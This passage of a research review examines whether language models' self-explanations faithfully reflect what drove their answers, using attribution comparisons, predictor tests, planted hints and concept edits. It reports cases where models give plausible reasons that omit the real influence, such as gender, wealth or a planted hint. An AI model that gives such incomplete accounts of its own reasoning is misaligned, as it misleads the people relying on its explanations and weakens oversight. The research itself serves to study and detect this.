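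They compared both selections with two gradient-based attribution methods. One multiplies each input by its gradient. The other, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), passes credit backwards through the network one layer at a time. Following the idea behind comprehensiveness, they then masked the words step by step and measured how much this reduced the correct answer's lead in probability over the wrong answer.

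Masking the words the model had listed produced the steepest drop, especially in the first 5% to 10% of the text masked. These words did at least as well as the ones people had marked. LRP did better than the simpler gradient method but was generally worse than the models at picking out the few most important words.

However, the test favoured the self-explanations. Their words were unranked, so Brandl and Eberle tested the listed words and masked those with the largest effect first. They did the same for the human selections, but masked the attribution methods' words in the order those methods ranked them. When they masked the models' words in random order, the drop was smaller. The experiment therefore shows that the lists contain influential words, but it is weaker evidence that self-explanations beat attributions.

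The attribution methods often gave their highest scores to formatting, such as the hidden marker that opens every text. In the news articles, they also gave high scores to dates and to source labels such as "Reuters" and "CNN". Brandl and Eberle explain that these methods divide credit across the model's whole input, including the instructions, and that the model needs the opening marker for its internal processing. A high score for the marker may be correct, because removing the marker could change the output, but it doesn't help someone find which sentence in the article the model treated as evidence of forced labour.

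### Using attributions to check a self-explanation

In *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025) calculated one set of attribution scores for a model's answer and another for the explanation it wrote afterwards. They left punctuation and formatting marks out of the scores, then compared the two rankings of the words in the question. If the same words led to both the answer and the explanation, the rankings should agree.

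For two Llama models answering multiple-choice questions, the average rank correlation between the models' explanations and the feature attributions was 0.11 to 0.22 for LIME and 0.39 to 0.46 for a version of integrated gradients. Training the models to write explanations that agreed better with one method's attributions also improved agreement on new kinds of question, but it did not improve agreement with the other method's attributions.

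The low correlations suggest that different words influence the answer and the explanation, but they don't show that the explanation is false. A model might correctly write that "sails" mattered to its answer while other words in the question shaped how it phrased the explanation. The result also depends heavily on the attribution method, as do the results of *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (2025), which audits self-explanations about financial data against SHAP scores. If a self-explanation disagrees with the SHAP scores, either could be wrong.

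### Predicting how a model will answer a similar question

A different approach is to test whether an explanation helps someone predict the model's other answers. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, did this with 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They turned seven datasets into yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient has heart disease or whether an employee will leave. They paired each question with another from the same dataset that differed in at most two features, for a total of 7,000 pairs.

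Another language model, the predictor, saw the first question and its answer, then guessed how the original model would answer the second. It guessed once without the explanation and once with it. The researchers averaged the results over five predictors and calculated the normalized simulatability gain,

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

The NSG is the share of the possible improvement in the predictors' accuracy that the explanation produces. For GPT-5.2, accuracy rose from 72.5% to 82.05%. The largest possible improvement was 27.5 percentage points, so the NSG was about 35%. A score of 100% would mean that the predictors always guessed correctly with the explanation, and a negative score would mean that it misled them.

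All 18 models had positive average scores, from 11.0% to 36.5%. Scores varied widely by subject. The score was 42.8% for questions about diabetes but only 6.0% for moral dilemmas about whom a car should hit. On the dilemmas, one version of Gemma 3 scored −30.4%.

The explanation was "highly misleading" for 5.8% to 15.1% of the pairs, depending on the model, meaning that it led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car continue into four men rather than swerve into four women. It explained that the numbers were equal and that it would avoid taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. The sex of the pedestrians was therefore a cause of GPT-5.2's choice, but the explanation didn't mention it.

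### Does a model know more about itself than an outsider?

Without explanations, the predictors often expected an answer to change when it stayed the same. The explanations made this error less common, but any sensible explanation might do the same, even one that reveals nothing specific to the model.

Mayne and colleagues tested this by replacing each self-explanation with one from a model of a different family that had given the same answer. The self-explanations scored higher for every family, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points of NSG. For the GPT-5 family, NSG was 35.9% with self-explanations and 31.7% with explanations from other models.

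The researchers conclude that models have some privileged access to their own decision-making. The advantage was consistent but small, with outsiders' explanations achieving at least 88% of the score in every family. Models may weigh the evidence in similar ways, so an outsider's explanation can also be right about the model. A high NSG is therefore mostly evidence that an explanation contains useful information, and only weak evidence that the model used privileged access to produce it.

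Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, found no privileged access in a stricter test. They trained two models with about 8 billion parameters to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own behaviour. They also trained each model to predict the other's behaviour, using the same data the other was trained on. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own. The outsiders in the earlier study were not trained to predict the model they were compared with. They explained their own answers, which happened to match that model's, so they may have done worse because they didn't know how it usually behaves.

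### Planted hints

An explanation can help predict a model's answers well on average and still leave out the one thing that changed a particular answer. Researchers look for such omissions by asking a multiple-choice question with and without a hint, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is (B)". If the model switches to B only when the hint is present, the hint caused the prediction, and a complete explanation should mention it. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues used similar biasing cues to show that language models often write convincing reasons that leave out the real influence.

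More recent models reason at length before they answer, but this has not solved the problem. *Lie to Me* (2026) tested 12 open-weight reasoning models from nine families. The rate of faithful reasoning, meaning how often a model admitted to following a hint, differed by 50 percentage points between models and also depended on the kind of hint.

One objection is that reasoning can be faithful without naming the hint, and *Lie to Me* cites work by Zaman and Srivastava that supports this. For instance, a hint could lead a model to look for arguments for B, and those arguments could then produce the answer. The written steps would be part of the cause, but a reader would still not learn from them that removing the professor's opinion would change the answer.

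Karvonen and colleagues used hints to test whether models can learn to report such influences. They trained Qwen3.5-397B to write explanations of its behaviour in ordinary conversations, using evidence from experiments on its prompts. Its accuracy at attributing its answers to planted hints rose from 0.59 to 0.68, although the training included no such hints. Claude Opus 4.8, which saw only the transcript, scored 0.64. The same training did not help a model with 8 billion parameters.

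Results on questions with planted hints may generalize poorly to ordinary questions. Karvonen and colleagues cite a training method that improved performance by 35 percentage points on hints but by only 2 on benchmark questions without them. Mayne and colleagues add that newer models are less likely to follow a planted hint. A test that counts only the cases where a hint worked will therefore have fewer cases.

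### Changing one concept in the question

Concept-intervention tests look for influences that were already in the question. In an example from *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025), GPT-3.5 had to choose between a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman for a nursing job, and it chose the woman 74% of the time. When the researchers swapped only the candidates' genders, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations cited age and skills but never gender.

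To measure this systematically, they use a second language model to list the concepts in a question, such as age or gender, and to rewrite the question with one concept changed or removed. The effect of a concept C on the answer to a question x is

effect(C) = average over new values c′ of D(P(answer | x with C = c′) ‖ P(answer | x)).

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if two probability distributions are the same and grows as they become more different. The researchers also measure how often the model's explanations name the concept as an influence. The faithfulness score is the correlation between the effects and these mention rates, so it is high if the explanations mostly mention the concepts that change the answer.

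In one question, a rich man and a low-income man were helping with a bake sale, and the models had to choose which of them was "generally incompetent". The low-income man was asking for help with measurements, while the rich man was checking the oven. The table gives the results for two models.

| Concept | GPT-3.5, effect | GPT-3.5, mentioned | GPT-4o, effect | GPT-4o, mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
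| What each man was doing | 0.37 | 100% | 0.03 | 100% |
| The event they signed up for | 0.04 | 2% | 0.03 | 0% |
| Their wealth | 0.28 | 2% | 0.64 | 0% |

Wealth affected GPT-4o's answer most, but the model's explanations never mentioned it. They always mentioned the tasks, which barely affected the answer. GPT-4o almost always answered "undetermined" and gave the question's ambiguity as the reason. But when the researchers removed the information about wealth, it frequently chose the man who was asking for help, although the question was no less ambiguous. The researchers suggest that safety training makes the model cautious about questions that mention social groups, and that its explanations omit this.

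Over 30 questions about social bias, the faithfulness scores were 0.75 for GPT-3.5, 0.62 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.56 for GPT-4o. Over 30 medical questions, the scores were 0.50, 0.30 and 0.34, respectively. In one medical case, Claude's explanations never included the patient's mental state on arrival, which had the largest effect on its answer, but always included the vital signs, which had a much smaller effect.

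These models date from 2024 or earlier, and their scores are imprecise. The 90% interval for GPT-4o on the bias questions runs from 0.24 to 0.86. A correlation for a single question can also be hard to interpret. Claude scored 0.45 on the bake sale question, but all three concepts had an effect of only 0.03, so there was almost no effect for its explanations to identify. The individual omissions are stronger evidence than the ranking of the models.

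Karvonen and colleagues automated a similar process for behaviour that nobody had planned. In one case, Gemma 3 misread a function that returned random numbers, giving the wrong range in 26 of 30 attempts. An AI agent suspected that the parameter names "max" and "min" caused the error and replaced them with "a" and "b". The error then occurred in 1 of 30 attempts.

### Looking inside the model

In *NeuroFaith*, Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues (2026) checked explanations against a model's internal activity instead of editing the question. They used questions that require two steps, such as which country the director of the film *Persona* comes from. An explanation that names Ingmar Bergman counts as faithful if a decoding method finds Bergman in the relevant part of the network while it processes the question. Between 48% and 69% of explanations passed when models answered correctly, and between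 33% and 60% passed when they answered incorrectly.

The test shows that a concept is present in the network, but not that the model used it. Changing the internal activity and seeing whether the answer changes would test causation more directly. A failed test is also ambiguous, because the decoding method may have missed a concept that was there.

Karvonen and colleagues found that three tools for describing a model's internal activity also picked up features without reliably showing which ones caused its behaviour. An AI agent used the tools to predict whether an edit to a prompt would change the model's behaviour. None of them improved its predictions over reading the transcript alone. The descriptions usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but among edits that changed the behaviour, one tool's descriptions explicitly identified the feature as the cause in only 0.6%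 of cases. The study did not include LIME or SHAP, which work by changing the input and would have broken its rule against interventions.

### Do these tests suit self-explanations?

*From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) argues that existing tests of faithfulness are unsuitable for self-explanations. Language models can give different answers to the same question, so an answer that changes after an edit may have changed by chance. They are also sensitive to trivial details such as a comma, so the change may come from the edit's wording rather than its meaning. And they may ignore the text and answer from what they learned in training, or react to the edited text looking unnatural.

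Researchers can solve the first problem by asking the question many times. Matton and colleagues collected 50 answers to each version, and Karvonen and colleagues collected 30 for their evaluations. The second problem requires control edits that change the wording but not the concept. If these edits change the answer just as much, the researcher can't attribute the change to the concept.

A third, harder problem is that some models still assign a sentiment to a review after every emotional word has been deleted. Herrewijnen and colleagues acknowledge that this can be evidence against an explanation that attributes the answer to those words. But the words might have determined the original answer, with the model guessing only once they were missing. Replacing a word with its opposite would distinguish these possibilities better than deleting it.

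Realistic edits are also difficult to make. Mayne and colleagues report that rewriting one concept at a time in breast cancer records produced medically inconsistent patients, so they used real cases from the datasets instead. But their pairs can differ in two features at once, so it is not always clear which feature caused a changed answer.

Herrewijnen and colleagues want researchers to judge self-explanations by whether they help people make better decisions, as well as by whether they are faithful. They add that researchers would still need to test faithfulness because nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation.

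### Which comes closer to what the model relied on?

Researchers have applied the concept tests to attributions and self-explanations separately, so the tests do not settle which are more faithful. Matton and colleagues tested only self-explanations. In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) tested several methods, including a version of SHAP for concepts, but not self-explanations.

Toker and colleagues wrote causal equations for three simulated settings, including one in which nurses face violence at work. GPT-4o turned the resulting values into realistic texts. To change a concept, the researchers updated everything it affects in the equations and regenerated the text with the same background details. They then compared the change in a model's prediction with each explanation method's estimate.

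In each of the two examples with listed results for the concept version of SHAP, it found only one of the three concepts with the largest average effects on the model. The best method looked for a similar text that already had the new value of the concept and compared the model's predictions for the two texts. Even this method ranked the effects of two changes correctly only about 74% of the time.

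The two approaches also fail in different ways. The masking experiment suggests that self-explanations are good at finding relevant passages in a long text, but they can consistently leave out influences such as gender or a planted hint. Attributions are calculated from the model's behaviour, so they don't depend on its explanation. But scores for single words can understate a concept that several words express. For example, if LIME deletes "man" from the nursing question, "he" still reveals the candidate's gender.

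The most reliable way to test whether a specific part of the input influenced a model's answer is to change that part and ask again, as with a suspected hospital tag on an X-ray.

### A model's reasons and the causes of the outcome

Even a self-explanation that passed all these tests would describe only the model's answer, not the outcome being predicted. In the simulations by Toker and colleagues, the same change has measurably different effects on the model's prediction and on the simulated outcome. The table shows average effects in the workplace violence setting.

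| | Effect of race | Effect of gender |
|---|---|---|
| On the simulated risk of violence | 0.484 | 1.271 |
| On GPT-4o's prediction | 0.724 | 0.594 |
| On a fine-tuned Qwen-2.5's prediction | 0.691 | 1.314 |

A faithful explanation of GPT-4o's predictions would rank race above gender, although gender has a much larger effect on the simulated risk. Qwen had learned the correct order from training on the simulated data, so a faithful explanation of its predictions would rank gender above race.
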